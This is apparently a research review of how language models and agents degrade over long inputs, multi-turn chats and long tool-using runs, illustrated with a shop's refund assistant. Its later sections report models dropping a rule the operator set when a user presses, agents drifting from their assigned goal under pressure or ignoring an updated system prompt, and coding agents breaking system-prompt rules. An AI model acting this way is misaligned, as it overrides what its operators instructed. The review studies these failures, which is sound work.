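The evidence is much weaker for large models. Du and colleagues tested the three commercial models only with blank space, and didn't check whether they could recite the input because they sometimes refused to recite a long one. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, which is a lot for easy problems with only blank space added. It lost about 3 points on programming and 1 on multiple choice, and remained perfect on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics and lost less than 4 on each of the others. The Claude results are hard to interpret because the published figures for the sums and programming are identical, which suggests a copying error. The paper's abstract reports drops of 13.9% to 85% across all five models despite perfect retrieval, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost far less, so that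 range mainly describes Llama and Mistral.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy that takes two requests. The model first reads the long input and recites the parts relevant to the question. It then solves the problem in a fresh context that contains only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so a few points of the gain are probably unrelated to length.

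The gains for GPT-4o were smaller. On RULER, an established test that includes questions about collections of documents, its score on the harder of two tasks rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. On the easier task, the remedy made no difference at 128,000 tokens. The remedy depends heavily on the recital, because the model can't use anything it left out when it solves the problem. Du and colleagues found that the remedy lowered the open models' scores on RULER because they recited the wrong material. For the shop, the remedy would mean two requests for each customer message, and the first would still have to include the whole manual.

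### Where the strongest models stand

Models have improved a lot since these experiments. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on a combined index of capability tests, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Recent long-input results come from these or closely related models and vary widely depending on the task.

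MRCR v2 tests whether a model can find one of several nearly identical items. A long conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about the same animal, each followed by a different poem, and the model has to reproduce the sixth. It can't find that poem by matching words alone, because all eight requests match. The number of items stays the same as the conversation grows, so the test comes close to Chroma's ideal of a fixed task.

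Scores on it have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, from December 2025, describes that model as the first the company had seen come near 100% with four items, at up to 256,000 tokens. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March 2026, that was also as far as the model's context window went, and a decline beyond it came into view once GPT-5.4 accepted a million tokens. By September, the decline had mostly gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores with eight items:

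| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. The figures support that for this kind of search. But OpenAI maintains the test and sells the model, and its table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini. The table also lists each model's best score across all effort settings, which control how much the model reasons, so a business that chooses a lower setting to save money may get worse results.

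GraphWalks gives the model a long list of connections between points with meaningless names, and answering requires more than finding a passage. In one version, the model must follow the connections outward from a given point for several steps. In an easier version, it only has to name the points that lead directly to a given one. The F1 score penalises both missing points and wrong ones, and a perfect answer gets 100.

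The website Agentpedia repeats results from Anthropic's June 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the multi-step version at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier version at a million tokens.

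The two scores at a million tokens differ by 18 points, although the inputs are equally long. Most of Mythos 5's errors at that length therefore came from having to follow connections through the input. The drop in its score between 256,000 tokens and a million is harder to interpret, because the network grows with the input.

MLCR-AA, designed by the company Wisedocs, is closer to office work. Models answer questions by combining information from long, fragmented medical records, as people who review insurance claims do. A response passes if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a pass rate of only 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each.

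The same page lists separate scores for completeness and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best completeness score, at 64.8%. It passed only 41.7% of the time, so roughly 23% of its responses covered everything required but contradicted the record somewhere. GPT-6.2 Sol had the best accuracy score, at 98.9%, but was not among the top three by pass rate, which suggests that it often left things out. An insurer choosing between these models would have to decide whether omissions or contradictions are worse.

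The strongest models now have almost no difficulty picking out one passage among similar ones, even in inputs of up to a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs more than four times as long as LongMemEval's full histories. Combining many passages correctly remains difficult. It is less clear how much of that difficulty comes from length, because MLCR-AA, unlike Chroma's test with chat histories, doesn't compare the long records with a short extract. Some of the questions might be hard even if the model were given only the right pages.

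### How padding differs from real documents

All the controlled experiments use padding unrelated to the question, whereas much of the shop's manual is about the same products and the same kinds of problem. Chroma cites a test named Latent List that shows why this difference could matter. The model has to follow a fixed number of changes to a list in a short program, which researchers lengthen with lines that don't affect the answer. Lines that change the list and then undo the change do more harm than lines that only print something. The model has to work through the changes to determine that they cancel out.

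For a question about returning a blender, the manual contains many passages that are related but don't answer it, such as warranty exclusions, delivery terms and the rules for faulty goods. Experiments that add essays or blank space probably understate the harm these passages can do. Chroma also expects larger declines in real applications, because they require more than finding one sentence, but it didn't measure those declines.

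Experiments with inert padding can measure how much extra text harms a model's answers, but not how much the surrounding text in a real document helps. The page after the returns policy may say that opened kitchen appliances are an exception, and a heading may make it clear that a rule applies only to business customers. In LongMemEval, people had already labelled the relevant parts of each history, so the short version could leave out everything else without losing the answer. Nobody has labelled the shop's manual this way, so if the shop gave the model only the paragraph that best matched the customer's question, it might leave out the exception.

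Most of these tests also guarantee that the answer is somewhere in the input, but customers often ask about things the manual doesn't cover. To answer correctly, the assistant has to notice that the information is missing. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, which tests whether models can tell that a piece of text is absent, and performance on it also fell as the input grew.

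## Experiments that give the information over several turns

When a customer supplies the facts over several messages, the assistant's early guesses stay in its context. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this harms results. The researchers work at Microsoft and Salesforce, which both sell AI assistants. They split about 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, then compared how 15 models did when an instruction arrived whole and when it arrived one piece per turn.

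### One instruction in five pieces

One of the instructions is a school mathematics problem about a boy named Jay, who is making snowballs. In the split version, the model learns the following, one item at a time:

1. The user wants to know how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight.
2. Jay will be fighting his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

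The correct answer is five hours, because eight of each hour's 20 snowballs melt, leaving 12. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably give three hours, which is reasonable based on the information so far. It then has to change that answer when a later piece mentions the melting.

The first piece always states the goal. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and chooses which piece to reveal next, so it can respond if the tested model asks a question. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the pieces run out. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the final version of the paper that this scoring favours the split conversations, since a model can try an answer at every turn and gets credit for its best one.

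Even so, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. This is a relative figure, meaning that models kept about 61% of the score they got with the whole instruction. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, show how much the loss varied by task:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
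| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones, and the two that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Long inputs can't explain the loss, because every task took fewer than 20,000 tokens and most took fewer than 8,000.

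### Why the order of arrival matters

The middle column of the table is a control. Splitting an instruction means rewording it, which might lose information or make it harder to understand, so Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in a single message. With the list, models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so most of the 39% loss came from receiving the same content over several turns.

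But spreading the pieces over several turns both delays some facts and puts the model's own replies between them. A further test helps to separate these effects. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user told the model that its answers had been wrong and restated every piece in one message. GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The last message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come largely from the earlier conversation.

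Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. A translation task supports this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. New sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that some snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the snowball math problem.

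### Lower best results and much more variation

Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times for each model, so they could split the drop in performance into two parts. They measured best-case ability by a model's 90th-percentile score, roughly its score in the best run out of ten, and unreliability by the gap between that score and the 10th percentile. In split conversations, best-case ability fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's scores fell from 82 to 71 in good runs and from 68 to 24 in bad runs.

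Four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong, which makes the measure rather crude for them. An instruction that a model solves in five runs out of ten gets 100 for its good runs and 0 for its bad ones. The result therefore means that models could still solve most of the problems in some runs, but no longer consistently. Even if the assistant handles a conversation well when the shop tries it once, it may give the next customer a wrong answer to the same messages.

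Two simple remedies did little to help in split conversations. The first was to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. This shrank GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it had the whole instruction, but a gap of about 30 points remained in split conversations. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. The second remedy, a system prompt that warned the model to expect incomplete requests, improved scores by only about 1%.

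### Newer models and real conversations

The problem persists in newer models. Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder says the new experiment compared split conversations with the single-message list, and the original drop measured that way was about 36%.

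*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) examined the cause further by replaying split conversations with GPT-5-mini and regenerating only the last reply. With the full conversation in its context, GPT-5-mini solved 15.8% of the programming problems. It solved 64.4% when a second model first summarized the request from the user's messages alone, then replaced the conversation with that summary if it found a fault in the earlier replies. The researchers had selected difficult cases, so these scores can't be compared with the average drop of 39%.

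The second model was vulnerable to the same problem. When it could also see the assistant's replies while working out the request, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't solve this, so the researchers had to remove the replies from its context.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, show that models retain the ability to solve the problems. Five small open models scored at least 31% lower in split conversations. The researchers then trained each model, without answers from a stronger model, to respond at the end of a conversation as it would have if the same information had been listed in a single message. This closed 75% to 100% of the gap in mathematics. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also attribute the drop to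 a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability.

It is less clear how often real customers trigger the problem. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, though they expect real losses to be larger, because real users are less predictable than the simulated one and their conversations don't always supply everything the model needs. On the other hand, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, judged that 36.4% of the later user messages in real chats could be answered without any of the earlier conversation.

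Huang and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-5.2, write the next reply in a chat with and without their own earlier replies in the context. Shortening each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary often gave results at least as good as the full text, as judged by GPT-5. Removing the replies lowered quality modestly. In one chat, a user got code for one method of plotting data, then asked for another. The model carried over a setting from the first method that caused a bug in the second, but wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed. Old replies can cause errors in ordinary chats too, but the evidence there doesn't suggest a loss anywhere near 39%.

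### Changes in stated views and actions

The problems in these tests have correct answers, but a conversation can also change a model's answers to questions of judgement. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them talk or read, and then asked it again. They use "belief" to mean only what a model states or does. They measured stated views by having the model choose between two opposing statements. They measured actions by giving it a task, such as deciding whether to book a vegan restaurant, in which each choice implied a view.

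In the debate condition, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of questions about whether to grant a risky request. In another condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. In a third, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then answered survey questions on subjects like gun control and abortion. In a fourth, models researched such topics themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed. Geng and colleagues didn't include Gemini or Grok in the debates.

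| Model | Views after debate | Actions after debate | Views after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

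Persuasion changed GPT-5's stated views even more, by 72.7% when the other model relied on factual information. Research had less effect, changing stated views by 1.7% for GPT-5 and about 11% for Grok 4.

Some of these answers would have differed between two identical runs anyway. This variation must be small for GPT-5 on political questions, since only 1.7% of its answers changed after research. The debate figures are harder to judge because Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which one model had agreed to help and another had refused, so many of them were probably borderline. A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse, since a model that is given a good argument arguably should change its answer.

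The mismatch between stated views and actions matters more for deployment. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated views but 40.0% of its actions. In the persuasion tests, stated views changed in the first few rounds, whereas actions kept changing throughout the conversation. If a customer spends ten messages arguing that she deserves a refund, the shop has to check whether the assistant would issue it, because asking the assistant what the refund policy is may not reveal a change in how it would act.

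### Losing an assigned character

Developers train chat models to respond as a helpful assistant, and a long conversation can weaken that character as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, measures this inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found a direction in the space of these numbers that is linked to the assistant character. If h is the list of activations and v is a list of the same length that represents the direction, then the model's position along it is the single number

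h · v = h<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + h<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>.

The usual assistant is towards one end of this axis, a position the researchers describe as "somewhat fragile". People can deliberately push a model away from that end with certain prompts, but it can also move away in some kinds of natural conversation without anyone intending it.

Anyone with access to the activations could track this number from turn to turn and might notice a change before the replies look strange. A shop that rents a commercial model usually can't see the activations, so it has to judge by the replies. Even with access, it would need to know whether a given movement along the axis makes wrong answers more likely, since a model could sound less like an assistant and still get the returns policy right.

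### Whether drift levels off

People often assume that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre and colleagues, who measured each model's divergence from GPT-4.1 at every turn, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. They describe the divergence D from one turn to the next as

D<sub>t+1</sub> = D<sub>t</sub> + g(D<sub>t</sub>) + η<sub>t</sub> − δ<sub>t</sub>.

Here g is the systematic change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g lowers the divergence D when it is high and raises it when it is low, D will fluctuate around some level D*. Regular reminders should lower D*.

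They tested this on two tasks with open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to use three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. The second used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The tested model played the customer, so the results provide little direct evidence of how an assistant would drift.

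Divergence didn't increase steadily in either task. In τ-bench, reminders of the goal at turns four and seven lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of the replies rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

The evidence for a force that pulls the model back is much weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the rewriting results,

D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + bD<sub>t</sub>,

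and took a negative b as a sign of such a force, with the stable level at −a/b. But b would be negative even if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, simply because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. In that case b should be about −1, and the line should explain about half of the variation. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. Its results thus look like noise around a constant level, which is evidence against steady growth but not evidence that the model would recover after going astray.

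The other fits raise further doubts. The equation implies that the distance from the stable level is multiplied by 1 + b at each turn. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which makes the multiplier −1.44, so each deviation would lead to a larger one in the opposite direction and the divergence would never settle. With reminders, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for this model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although the paper describes a consistent fall. Eight turns give only seven changes to fit, so the estimates are imprecise and can't show what happens by turn thirty.

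Results can also be stable but poor. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's score on its bad runs fell from 81 with the whole instruction to 38 with two pieces and 19 with eight. Most of the drop came with the first split, though these instructions were unusually complex. The same study also tested a reminder in which the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, which raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3%. Reminders seem to help, but they recover only a small part of the loss.

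### Forgetting a rule or giving way

In the rewriting task, a model that turns informal may have lost track of the original rule, or it may be doing what the user has just asked. A small test in *The lighthouse* (EshAlora, October 2026) illustrates the difference. In it, 19 models played out a story for thirty turns and were told to end every reply with the same fixed line. The first message ruled out any exception, even if the user later asked for one. In eight of the thirty messages, the user tried to get the model to break the rule. Nearly every model ran only once, for a total of 20 runs, so the ranking of the models means little.

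Eleven models wrote the line correctly in all thirty replies, and two small older ones never did. In message 28, the user stepped out of the story, said the test was over and asked the model to drop the line. Thirteen models refused, and four agreed, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had also left the line out at four earlier traps that asked it for something, such as a one-word answer. Poor memory probably doesn't explain this, because the model kept track of a detail it had invented for eighteen turns after inventing it. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 dropped the line when nothing in the message prompted it.

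A reminder may help a model that has lost track of a rule, but a model can also break a rule it has kept track of because it puts a newer request first. In the lighthouse test, the same person wrote the rule and the newer request, so following the request was at least defensible. That is harder to defend in the shop's case, where the shop set the rule against promising refunds and a customer asks to break it. To find out which failure its model has, the shop could test it in one long conversation where refunds come up only at the end, and another where the customer keeps asking for an exception.

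## Experiments with agents whose context grows as they work

By the time the shop's assistant has made twenty look-ups to handle a complicated return, its context is much longer, it has had twenty chances to make a mistake, and it rereads any mistake it has made. Because these three factors increase together, a late failure could come from any of them, and researchers have to build artificial runs to separate their effects.

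A run of twenty steps is ordinary for an agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an average of 28 steps on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and 33 on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. Some runs reached 200 steps.

### How errors compound

A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it needs, each of which must go right. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, errors are independent and no error can be undone, the agent completes a task with horizon H with probability

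P(success) = r<sup>H</sup>.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps as to a list of instructions. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 74% of 30-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the horizon at which an agent's success rate drops to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(r).

With r at 99%, an agent completes half of its 69-step tasks. With r at 99.9%, it completes half of its 693-step tasks. An improvement that would barely register on a one-step test therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

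The formula doesn't depend on context. An agent can be as reliable at step 100 as at step 1 and still fail most long tasks, so a low success rate on long tasks isn't evidence of drift. Drift would mean that r falls as the context fills up, and researchers have to compare late steps with early ones to detect it.

The formula is also too pessimistic when agents can correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that had already recovered from one error on their own. These agents recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. An agent that gets 97% of its steps right completes 40% of 30-step tasks if it never recovers from an error, and 68% if it fully repairs 56.8% of its errors. In practice, repairs help less than this, because an agent that recovers from one error may still have others that prevent it from finishing.

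### Number of steps or length of context

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether agents fail because of the number of steps or the length of the context. Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft AI who did the study independently, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In three of the tasks, the model receives a series of operations to carry out. It updates account balances, follows a variable through a series of assignments, or edits a short string of characters. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain by repeatedly calling a tool that reveals only the next point. A program checks every answer.

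The fourth task is closest to real agent work, and it gave the worst results. The table shows how often six of the nine models succeeded.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
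| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure probably comes from about 15 runs, since all of them are multiples of one fifteenth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did badly even with two steps, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, never succeeded, although the paper's summary describes every model as falling from near-perfect success. Mittal ran out of money for the tool task before finishing the 32-step runs.

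Mittal concludes that success follows the compounding formula, which fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the tool task, however, several models' success rates fell much faster than the formula predicts. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 67% of the time with eight steps, so the formula predicts 45% with sixteen, but the actual rate was 0%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the formula predicts 76%, but the actual rate was 13%. A developer who tested these models only up to eight steps and applied the formula would have greatly overestimated their success on longer tasks.

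Reliability also fell within long runs, where average accuracy per step was 58% in the first third and 44% in the last. Part of this decline may be one error counted several times, because a wrong account balance makes later reports of that balance wrong too. Some failures had little to do with reasoning. In 21% of runs, the model wrote something that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often at longer horizons.

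To find the cause, Mittal ran the three tasks without tools under three conditions. In the first, the model received one operation per turn and saw the full history. In the second, it saw a shortened history and a record of the current state. In the third, it received all the operations in one message. The full history gave the best results at every number of steps tested. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened one and 33% with a single message. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

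The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't support the second half. Shortening the history removed the model's own earlier work, as Mittal acknowledges, and the results may have worsened because the model needed that work. *T1* (2026) describes a case of this during an agent's training. Because of a configuration error, 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed, which left the agent with a short fragment. It began to repeat finished work, and its average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

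A fair test of length would also keep the steps the same and add text, which none of Mittal's conditions did. *LOCA-bench* (2026) comes closer by keeping an agent's task fixed while enlarging the simulated environment it has to search, for example by adding courses to a college's records. Other evidence suggests that a long history does matter. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, web agents that completed 40% to 50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed inside a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. They failed mostly because they lost track of the objective or got stuck repeating themselves.

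Steps and length may also affect different parts of the work, and a single value of r would hide these differences. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored three parts of each step separately, including only the first error of each kind so that one mistake wouldn't register repeatedly. The model had to recognise codes it had seen before, keep a count, and do some processing that required only the current item. As runs got longer, it made more recognition errors, mainly on codes it had last seen long before and on new codes it mistook for old ones. It made no counting errors, and its processing stayed about as accurate. Inserting extra text, however, harmed counting far more than processing.

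Mittal's projections for longer tasks also don't follow from the average per-step reliability the paper reports. That average is 0.61, and the projected success rate is 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. Most likely, Mittal applied the formula to each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. A model that gets 99% of steps right on one task and 23% on another has an average reliability of 61%. It would complete 92% of eight-step runs on the first task and almost none on the second, for an average of 46%. An average like this mostly reflects how many of the combinations were easy, so the 24% figure doesn't predict how any particular agent would do on a 100-step task.

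The choice of models also limits the results. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both date from 2024, and none of the nine models tested is among the leading models of 2026.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of past mistakes from the effect of context length by writing the model's history themselves. In their task, the model has a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. Each turn, the model receives one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

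The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an error in an earlier reply didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

When the history was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, because of the longer context alone. Larger models lost less, and the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less susceptible to it. They suggest that it arises because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which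 after a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

The effect disappeared in this task when Qwen3 models used their reasoning mode. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their training, which rewards solving the task, may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work out each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't have the same benefit. Telling models to check the previous total first helped the Gemma models in early turns, but the checks used up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner.

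Gemma3 12B also did better the fewer old turns it kept, whereas Mittal's models did worse with a shortened history. The tasks probably explain the difference. To update a running total, a model needs only the latest total, the new word and the dictionary, so deleting older turns removes errors without removing anything useful. Sinha and colleagues warn that a fixed cut-off works only for tasks like this one.

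Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies a per-step reliability of about 99.99%. Adding numbers in one reply is much easier than working with tools, and the gap between 99.99% and Mittal's 61% shows how much such figures depend on the model and the task.

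Later work found that some kinds of error in the context can still mislead reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put failed attempts at a problem in the context of 11 reasoning models and tested them on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, science and programming. The models tended to make similar mistakes in their new solutions, even when a label marked the failed attempts as incorrect. Performance fell less for the strongest models than for small open ones. GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse when it repeatedly tried to improve its own previous attempt. These results may differ from those of Sinha and colleagues because the earlier study planted only wrong totals, whereas a failed attempt gives the model a whole line of reasoning to imitate.

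Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. These judgements are subjective. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents see their own mistakes and carry on correctly.

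Removing a mistake from an agent's history doesn't undo its effects outside the agent's context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that deleting the record of an error made matters worse when the error's consequences remained. It points out that earlier experiments on self-conditioning planted errors in text that wasn't connected to any environment. If the shop's assistant has sent a courier to the wrong address, deleting that step from its context leaves the courier on the way and the assistant unaware of the problem.

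### Agents that stray from their goal

An agent can carry out each step correctly and still pursue the wrong aim. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in the simulated stock-trading task that *Inherited Goal Drift* later reused. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and emails then press it towards the other aim, though they never directly tell it to switch. The researchers scored goal drift by comparing each run with a baseline of the same model without the pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its assigned aim in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2.

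All four models drifted. After 30 steps under pressure, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared when the system prompt also told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other aim.

That remedy was not enough in another version, where the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main goal. Longer temporary phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed more often by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying stocks they should have avoided.

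Arike and colleagues then tested whether length alone caused the drift by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. Drift was much lower in almost every case and barely rose as the message got longer. Next, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool use with random text. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. This second test is weaker evidence because an agent that copies random text can't use its tools, so it gets the worst possible score without having adopted another goal. Most of the correlations with the original results were also too uncertain to rule out chance, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

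In *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer models resisted pressure to stray from their goal for 30 steps but often strayed after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal after taking over. In a harder version of the experiment with a temporary goal, most models strayed more when they took over after a 32-step phase than after a 16-step one. Only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered after the 32-step phase.

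The models that failed after the 32-step phase usually identified the goal correctly. They put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. They had inherited those holdings as well as the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the text caused the whole failure. GPT-5-mini became reliable when the system prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks already held. Results were also better in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order.

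One test in the same study is relevant to developers who change a system in stages. After 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to reverse the agent's goal, without announcing the change in a new message. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. If the shop changed its refund rule during a conversation, an assistant that kept to its old instructions in this way might apply the old rule until the customer started a new conversation.

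*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on programming work where a rule in the system prompt conflicted with a value such as privacy or security. Pressure in favour of that value made all three models break the rule significantly more often. More steps also increased violations, but much less consistently.

### Failures in a simulated vending business

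The longest of these experiments is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the takings, for up to 2,000 messages and around 25 million tokens. At each step it saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up.

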